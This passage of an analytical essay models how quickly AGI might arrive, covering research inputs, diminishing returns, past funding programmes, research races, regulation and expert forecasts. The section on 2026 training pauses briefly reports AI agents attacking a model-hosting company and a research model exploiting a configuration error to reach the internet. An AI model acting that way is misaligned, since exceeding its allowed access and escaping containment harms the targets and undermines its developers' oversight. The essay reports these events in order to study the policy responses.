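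The 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Few people have tried to get the best out of LSTMs at scale, and better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also leave 6.5-fold of the published gain unexplained. Their analysis stops at 2023, before models that reason step by step arrived. According to another study, that advance was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training.

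### Whether researchers can replace chips

A company with plenty of researchers but few chips could have them design smaller experiments, choose experiments more carefully, or work on theory. How much this helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula for this. With labour L and research computing power K both set to 1 today, total research effort F can be written as

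F = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight on labour. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = L^a × K^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas case.

Suppose that labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of spending in the estimate used earlier, and that a company multiplies its research labour by ten without buying more chips. If σ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1. Labour then contributes 1/3 × 1/10, or 0.033, and computing power contributes 0.667. These add up to 0.7, and 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43, so ten times the labour produces only 43% more research effort.

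| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3.0 times | 126 times | No limit |

The three cases are fairly similar for a company that hires ten times as many people, but very different for one whose AI can do the work of a thousand times as many. We therefore can't learn much from past hiring about what automated research would achieve, even though forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend on how much it would achieve.

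Buying only chips has a similar limit. If σ is 0.5, ten times the computing power with the same staff gives 2.5 times the effort, and even unlimited computing power gives only three times. To get ten times the effort, companies need more staff as well as more computing power.

Forecasts also depend on the weight given to labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research in the whole economy with the Cobb-Douglas formula and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that weight, ten times the labour yields five times the research effort. AI companies spend a much larger share of their budgets on equipment, so a forecaster who applies the 0.7 weight to them will probably overestimate how much extra researchers can do.

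Nobody has established σ for leading AI laboratories. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the computing power used for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this out of its model, which focuses on how far AI can replace human researchers. In the model, a better AI system helps by doing more work with each chip and by taking over tasks that only people could do before. Research requires every task to be done, so greater efficiency alone brings diminishing benefits while people still have to do some of the tasks.

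How much extra researchers help probably depends largely on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments on small models reliably predict which ideas will work, a thousand researchers can share the chips needed for one large training run. If ideas have to be tested at close to full size, as the results on the transformer suggest for some of them, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips, and they will wait longer as models grow unless the supply of chips grows too.

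### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

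Over four decades, the chip industry's research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor density doubled roughly 20 times in the same period, about once every two years. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of density. That is a very good return, although people often cite the growth in research effort as evidence that technologies stop responding to money.

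AI software seems to give a lower return. The earlier estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is that each doubling of research effort has produced roughly one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. By this measure, ideas are getting harder to find much faster in AI software than they did in chips. The comparison is rough because the AI estimate covers only a few years of an unusual boom and includes computing power as well as people in research effort.

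If doubling the total research done so far still doubles algorithmic efficiency, freezing research effort at today's yearly level would slow algorithmic progress quickly. Efficiency now doubles every seven and a half months. After a freeze, the next doubling would take 11 months, the one after that 22 months and the third almost four years, because each doubling needs as much research as the field has done up to that point and the yearly amount would no longer be growing.

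The return may be lower still. Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year on average from 2012 to 2023. If algorithms improve at that rate while effort triples each year, doubling effort yields only about 0.7 of a doubling in efficiency. For AI progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research effort by 23%, compared with 15% in the main estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. This calculation combines growth rates from different periods, so it is weak evidence on its own.

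AI could eventually do the extra research needed as new ideas become harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback: progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors.

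The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, an assumption that sceptics doubt. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. A forecaster who expects some research tasks to remain unautomated for decades could accept the model and still expect diminishing returns to prevent explosive growth for a long time.

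### Three past surges of funding

People who doubt that money speeds up progress on hard technical problems often cite failed government efforts. Several respondents to the 2009 survey mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project. Other common examples are DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and research on fusion power.

| Programme | Budget | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, from 1982) | Roughly $300–400 million over about a decade | Computers that could reason, converse and translate | Working parallel computers, but little commercial use and no general intelligence |
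| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military uses, including a self-driving vehicle | Advances in speech recognition and parallel computing, but no general intelligence |
| Fusion (US plan of 1980) | About $20 billion planned over 20 years, much of it never provided | A demonstration power plant by 2000 | No power plant |

Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It relied on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people write, and on special machines that could follow many lines of reasoning at once. The engineers built the machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy the special ones. The project received most of its planned funding and still did not produce intelligent computers, which is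 reasonable evidence that this method would also have failed with a somewhat larger budget.

The announcement alarmed other governments. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a history of the field that says the United States formed a research consortium in response and Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

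Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement behind this spending was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Most of the money was therefore not spent on trying to build AGI. Some expert systems were worth the cost, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank complained at the time that these programs used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computing had got cheaper. If they were right, the boom is better evidence of how money spreads existing ideas than of whether it produces new ones.

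*Strategic Computing* had broader aims, and Levin and Maas count it as a premature crash project for AGI. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles, and hoped that these demanding applications would advance the underlying science. The vehicle was eventually able to follow roads slowly under favourable conditions, but the programme never produced the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. DARPA shifted money from AI to faster computers in the late 1980s, so the second half of the programme was a weaker test of what AI funding could do.

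Fusion is a poor example of money failing to speed up research, because much of the planned money never arrived. In 1976, American officials drew up several funding plans, from a maximum effort that might produce a demonstration plant around 1990 to a low budget that would never produce one. In 1980, Congress passed a law setting a target of 2000, but funding then fell and stayed far below what the ambitious plans required. Supporters blame the budget for the delay, while sceptics point out that fusion also proved harder than physicists expected. Both may be right, but the programme never had full funding, so its effect is unknown.

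More recent fusion results don't settle the question. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers used far more energy than the reaction released. The international reactor ITER is still under construction, partly because its builders have to make and test very large components one after another. A bigger budget could shorten that part of the delay only a little.

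People usually infer from a programme's success or failure whether the science was ready or the problem was too hard for money to solve. Such examples are therefore nearly useless for judging AGI in advance, unless there is separate evidence of how ready the science was when the spending began.

A failed programme shows that the problem needed more effort than it received, or a different kind. But the two AI programmes were tiny by current standards. Together they cost about $1.4 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend that much on capital projects every 17 hours in 2026. Suppose someone in 1981 had thought AGI might cost anywhere from $100 million to $100 trillion, with every tenfold range equally likely. The failure of both programmes would have ruled out only the lowest costs, which together had about a fifth of the probability.

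Even that may be too strong a conclusion, since neither programme tested the methods that companies use now. Neural networks already existed in the 1980s, but the hardware of the time couldn't train one at today's scale. A government that had spent ten times as much on AI in 1983 might have funded more researchers and discovered useful ideas sooner, but it would still have had to wait for faster chips.

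## How competition and institutions change the date

Four companies racing to build AGI might get there four times as fast as one company alone, or hardly any faster. The simplest model of a race has N independent teams, each with the same hazard rate h, or yearly chance of success. The chance that somebody succeeds within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−Nht)

and the average wait for the first success is 1/(Nh) years. If h is 5%, one team takes 20 years on average and four teams take five.

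This assumes that every team's work adds something new. If half of the four teams' work repeats what a rival has already tried, the average wait doubles to ten years.

Secrecy makes such repetition more likely and stops teams from building on one another's results. Suppose the field consists of four equal teams that share nothing, so one team has to reach the difficulty D by itself. This takes about 15 months longer than if the teams pooled their work when effort triples every year, and 3.4 years longer when effort grows by 50% a year. The real delay is probably smaller, because researchers change employers and companies study one another's products.

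Competing teams can also all fail for the same reason. If all four teams use the same approach, and there is a 50% chance that it can't work, the chance that at least one team succeeds within ten years is 43%. If they use four different approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of being sound, the chance rises to 58%. With unlimited time, the figures are 50% and 94%.

Another weakness of the simple model is that it gives a team with ten years' experience the same chance of succeeding next year as one that started yesterday. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) let firms build up knowledge and found that, under some conditions, a firm that is behind works to catch up. A close follower brings the date forward on average, because it sometimes succeeds first. Miltersen and Schwartz also found that competition generally shortens development and makes success more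 likely, but at a higher total cost. That cost could matter for AI if it makes investors lose patience sooner.

### How failure discourages everyone

The teams may not know whether the problem has a solution at all. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that it does, and that each team's hazard rate is 5% if they are right. After T years of failure, their belief falls to

e^(−NhT) / (1 + e^(−NhT))

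| Years of failure | One team: belief that it is solvable | One team: chance of success next year | Four teams: belief that it is solvable | Four teams: chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.4% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.1% | 27% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.8% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% |

Four teams produce evidence four times as fast as one team, so they become discouraged faster. After about 11 years of failure, the four teams combined are less likely to succeed in the next year than a single team that has failed for as long.

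Suppose investors give up when their belief that the problem is solvable falls to 20%. They would abandon a single team after about 28 years and four teams after about seven. Competition shortens the search but doesn't change the probability of each outcome. In both cases, there is a 37.5% chance that somebody succeeds before investors would give up, and a 12.5% chance that investors give up on a solvable problem.

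Real firms would probably cut back gradually. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, show that firms reduce their research as they grow more pessimistic, and may leave the race. At a given level of pessimism, each firm tends to invest more when it has more rivals. But the number of rivals also changes how fast firms grow pessimistic, so adding rivals doesn't always increase each firm's research.

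AI companies have had many partial successes that encouraged them to continue. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) examines how a firm reacts when a rival completes an intermediate stage. The firm is now behind, but it also has reason to think the project may be easier than it had feared.

A rival's success can be strong evidence that the problem is easy. Suppose each stage takes an average of five years if the problem is easy and 50 years if it is hard, and that both are equally likely. If a rival completes a stage within a year, the chance that the problem is easy rises to 90%, and the expected time for another such stage falls from 27.5 years to 9.4. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 probably made other companies more optimistic in this way. Choi thinks the model may also help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because announcing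 it would encourage their rivals.

### When failure may only mean a bad idea

A team can also fail at an easy problem because it chose the wrong approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether the problem is hard or the approach is wrong. One of his examples is a computer scientist working on AGI who doesn't know which design to use or how large the system has to be.

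In Wu's model, the researcher must spend resources to come up with each new approach, which is either sound or flawed. Only a sound approach can succeed, and it succeeds faster if the problem is easy. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. If the researcher doesn't know, the best plan includes going back to old approaches.

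In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. The researcher works on the first approach until the chance that it is sound falls to 41%, then puts the same amount of effort into the second. When the second fails too, the problem looks harder, so the first failure seems less conclusive and the chance that the first approach is sound rises to 43%. The researcher then works on both for a while before trying a third.

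How long the search should go on depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem is merely slow to solve, the researcher should never stop trying new approaches. If a hard problem is impossible, the researcher should stop adding new ones at some point. In a version of the model with many small approaches, the chance that the problem is impossible after a period of failure is

δ / [δ + (1 − δ) × e^(−νx(1 − e^(−λt/x)))]

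Here δ is the initial chance that the problem is unsolvable, x is the breadth of the search, and t is the total effort. If the problem is solvable, each unit of breadth adds ν sound approaches on average, and each sound approach succeeds at rate λ.

Suppose δ and ν are both 0.5, λ is 1, and the researcher has spent ten units of effort. If all of it went into one unit of breadth, there is a 38% chance that the problem is solvable, and more work on the same approaches would hardly change that. If the researcher spread the effort over ten units of breadth, the chance is 4%. Similarly, if several companies failed to reach AGI by enlarging language models, that would be much stronger evidence against language models as a route to AGI than against AGI being possible.

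Contracts have to allow for both explanations of failure. Wu considers an investor who offers an entrepreneur a share of the value of success but can't see which approaches the entrepreneur tries. The entrepreneur bears the cost of coming up with new approaches but gets only part of the reward, so he tries too few and spends too long on each.

If the investor and the entrepreneur both know how hard the problem is, the investor should offer the entrepreneur the largest share for an early success and smaller shares for later ones. Early exploration is especially valuable because an approach added early can still succeed much later. If they don't know the difficulty, both become more pessimistic over time, and the investor may have to raise the share to keep the entrepreneur looking. The best share can therefore rise and fall, and the investor may tolerate or even reward early failure under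 the contract.

These results don't cover contracts with deadlines, which are common in research funding. They also concern only one entrepreneur, so they don't show how rivals would respond. But they suggest that if AGI needs a new idea, the way research is funded could delay it, because companies that reward staff for the next product release give them little reason to explore anything that might take years.

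### Whether governments can slow AGI

Governments could probably slow AGI only if it is expensive to build. They probably couldn't slow the route Byrnes expects, which might need only about ten chips. Even if AGI needs huge data centres, controls on hardware would weaken over time. Suppose a training run that produces AGI would cost $100 billion, governments block every run of that size, and groups they can't monitor could each spend $100 million. The controls would fail once the cost fell a thousandfold. If each year algorithms keep improving threefold and chips give 49% more performance per dollar, that would take 4.6 years. If governments also keep better chips from those groups, and algorithms improve by only 31% a year, the lowest rate in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, it would take nearly 26 years.

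Governments also need a reason to act before it is too late. AI that can do many ordinary jobs would probably alarm them. If it arrives several years before AI that can do AI research by itself, they will have time to bring large data centres under control, but they will have almost none if both arrive together.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American reports that the company loosely modelled the proposal on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part. The comparison works better if AGI requires large data centres, because inspectors can count them much as they counted missiles.

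### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came in August, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). Smaller runs continued. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted the largest run on August 28.

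The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause fits September 20, the date given elsewhere. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI cut training off from the internet and fixed flaws that its own agents had found.

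Anthropic then delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

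| Measure | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Using a new frontier model to build its successors | 14 days for each model |

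These pauses probably delayed AGI by less time than they lasted. Suppose the whole field stopped for six weeks, with D at 10 and effort otherwise tripling every year. If effort then rose to the level it would have reached without the pause, AGI would arrive about four days late. If effort instead resumed growing from its level before the pause, AGI would arrive six weeks late. The first case is probably closer to what happened, because companies can keep building data centres during a pause. But the field may be unable to make up some of the lost time, since researchers can't study a model until somebody has trained it.

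A pause at one company has a smaller effect. In the simple race model, if one of four equal teams stops for six weeks, the average date is only about ten days later. A pause by the leading company could matter more, but it can't delay AGI by longer than its lead over the next company.

The safeguards may delay AGI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Profile. If all AI research permanently required 20% more effort, and the effort available tripled every year, AGI would arrive about two months later. The actual delay should be smaller, because OpenAI monitors only its most capable models this way.

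Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If a new frontier model appeared every six months, a 14-day wait could lengthen each cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by up to 49%. The true figures would be lower because researchers could still use the previous model. UNN also reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

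### Laws, accords and export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He later proposed legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, since a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no specific thresholds. Unlike a computing cap, a capability threshold would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but regulators would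 still have to find the developers.

Critics want stricter limits, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would have to hold even after such a system became cheap enough for small groups to build. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to raise its safety standards also encourages rivals to race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Anthropic's effect on the date therefore includes the research it prompts elsewhere, which could easily outweigh a six-week delay.

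Agreements between governments and companies have not required anyone to slow down. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, due to start by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before a November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither measure limits training, though both might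 make a later agreement easier to reach.

American controls on chip exports do limit other countries' access to chips, but they mainly affect who reaches AGI first. If the controls leave a country with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have, and its stock still grows 2.5-fold a year, the country is about 1.8 years behind where it would have been. If an American company was going to build AGI first anyway, the controls don't delay the world's first AGI. But a longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken, which may be why Amodei wants to combine slower development at home with export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

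### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

War, regulation and other disruptions have a surprisingly small effect in one of the most sceptical published forecasts, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, and companies will have deployed it at scale. This threshold is much higher than AGI as defined here, because it includes physical work and large-scale use. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

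| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to do one person's work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| **All five technical and cost conditions** | **1.1%** |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
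| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All five conditions about disruptions** | **38%** |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a low forecast mostly because they doubt that AGI will become cheap and widespread by 2043, though they think the algorithms will more likely than not be invented by then. The technical and cost conditions reduce the chance of success by a factor of about 94, while the disruptions reduce it by a factor of less than three.

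Cost is the biggest single obstacle, and the estimate for it depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, while Davidson and Erdil use 10^15. One Nvidia H100 chip roughly matches Davidson and Erdil's figure, but it would take 100,000 to a million of them to match Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow for AGI needing far more or far less computation than a brain, but someone who started from 10^15 would probably give the cost condition a much higher probability.

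A more general objection, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge, is that multiplying many probabilities almost always gives a small number. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which would have to be about 80% for their product to exceed 10%. Slightly underestimating each probability therefore makes the final forecast far too low.

The method also fails if the estimates don't account for a factor that affects all the conditions. Suppose AGI needs five technical steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if AGI is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard, so each has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying the five 50% estimates gives 3%, but the true chance is about 30%, because all five steps will probably succeed if AGI is easy. A careful forecaster would raise the second estimate to 82% after assuming that the first step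 had succeeded, and the third to 89% after assuming that the first two had.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did estimate conditional probabilities. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. They add that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI. It is still hard to tell whether they adjusted their estimates enough. They say manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs few chips. AGI that is already cheap to run probably does need relatively few, so their 46% estimate for the expansion of chips and power looks low.

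The effect of disruptions on the forecast also depends on how hard the technical problem is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply a 62% chance that at least one disruption would derail AGI even if the technology were on track, but removing all the disruptions would raise their forecast by only 0.7 percentage points. For someone who gave the technical and cost conditions a 90% chance, the same disruptions would lower the forecast from 90% to 34%.

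## What evidence would show which scenario is true

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the technical and cost conditions for AGI a 1.1% chance, while an optimist who has seen the same progress might give them 90%. Both could be reasoning correctly from different starting probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that scenario is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

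In this illustration, two forecasters think the three scenarios are equally likely, and a new model then passes a difficult test.

| Scenario | Starting belief | First forecaster: chance of a pass | First forecaster: new belief | Second forecaster: chance of a pass | Second forecaster: new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 0.8 | 53% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Moderate | 33% | 0.5 | 33% | 0.75 | 33% |
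| Hard | 33% | 0.2 | 13% | 0.7 | 31% |

An impressive result is strong evidence for the easy scenario only if it would have been unlikely in the hard one. Two forecasters might see a model pass a test and agree on how likely a pass was if AGI is easy. But if one of them thinks companies can train models to pass such tests even if AGI is a long way off, the result will hardly change her mind.

The second forecaster should also learn little from a failure, which would raise her belief in the hard scenario only to 40%. A sceptic who dismisses every pass can't consistently treat a failure as decisive.

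If the model passed three unrelated tests, the first forecaster's belief in the easy scenario would rise to 79%. If all three tests measured the same skill, the second and third passes would add little, and the forecaster's belief should stay close to 53%. Several mathematics benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Forecasters often change their minds slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, about nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement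 between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### What difficulty current forecasts imply

In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast AGI under a strict definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

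The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that this doesn't happen by 2100. Including that chance gives a probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the overall median to around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions, which could lag behind the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving one, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

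The dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are much earlier. The median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In July 2026 the site showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Metaculus questions need criteria that somebody can check, and the RAND review argues that this requirement narrows the target and probably makes the dates earlier.

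The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 gave 2042 for AI that can do every task and 2098 for AI that can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses, that the analysis used 1,580 responses, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only a few combinations of year and probability, so analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

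The next table shows the difficulty D at which AGI would arrive on each median date, with effort at the end of 2026 set to 1. In the middle case, effort triples every year until the end of 2032, then yearly spending stays level, as in the earlier example based on Todd's argument.

| Forecast | Median | D if effort grows 20% a year | D if the boom ends in 2032 | D if effort always triples yearly |
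|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | 18 | 5,600 | 43 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if before 2100 | 2050 | 80 | 9,500 | 280 billion |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | 500,000 | 33,000 | 2 × 10^34 |

So we can infer very little about difficulty from a forecast date alone. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could think it needs 80 times today's effort or 280 billion times. If the boom ends in 2032, the 18-year gap between the Metaculus and panel forecasts corresponds to only a 16-fold difference in D, because each year after the boom adds much less in proportion to past effort.

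For a forecast period ending in 2040, R would reach 13 with growth of 20% a year and about 4,600 with the boom that ends in 2032. If forecasters expect that boom, the Metaculus median falls in the moderate scenario and the other three forecasts fall in the hard one, although the date for every task is only just inside it. None of the four forecasts implies that AGI is impossible.

The RAND review recommends asking forecasters how their timelines would change under different levels of investment. Their answers would reveal much more about how difficult they think AGI is. A forecaster whose date moves by decades when spending changes believes in something like the moderate scenario, while one whose date barely moves thinks either that AGI is nearly finished or that it depends on ideas that more spending wouldn't produce.

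People can also expect AGI soon while believing that an important idea is missing. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers thought AGI already existed, and Playtech reports that another 43.7% expected it within five years, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have been in both groups if everyone answered both questions. The poll counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than the panel's.

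### The record of earlier forecasts

AI systems have often reached particular achievements sooner than forecasters expected. In July 2025, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Something similar happened during the 2026 survey. The longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

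The RAND review cites a study of 95 AI predictions, in which experts' dates for AGI were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the data were limited.

The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern. The median wait for AI that can do every task fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the latest one, so the predicted date has moved closer instead of receding. But 18 years is also within the range people have given for decades.

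AGI has not arrived by the definitions most forecasters use, so only predictions of dates that have passed can have failed so far. Their failure therefore doesn't show that people usually expect AGI too soon. A prediction of 2150 could be far too late, but nobody can show that yet. Forecasts of particular achievements can be proved wrong in either direction, but their record shows only that people underestimated progress on tests.

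Forecasters who often revise their timelines have moved them both later and earlier. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. His group then shortened its timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

### The questions on which experts divide

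The RAND review, which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, traces most of the disagreement to three questions. The first is whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI. The second is how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. The third is how fast AI will improve after it matches people at important cognitive tasks, including AI research.

Only the first question is directly about difficulty. The speed of adoption matters to forecasts that count deployment as part of AGI, as some economists' do. The answer to the third question affects how fast R grows.

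Some sceptics think that current systems can neither become AGI nor invent a design that could. If they are right, automating research would speed up work on existing methods without removing the main obstacle, which is the lack of such a design.

The RAND review rates trends in computing power and investment as the most robust signals and specific dates as among the weakest. But computing power and investment mostly show how fast R is growing and are weak evidence about D. For example, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* would count a yearly doubling of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and of the big companies' AI spending by late 2026 as evidence for short timelines. Nvidia's total revenue has since grown that fast, and the largest companies' spending plans come close, but both could happen just as easily if AGI needed a million times more effort.

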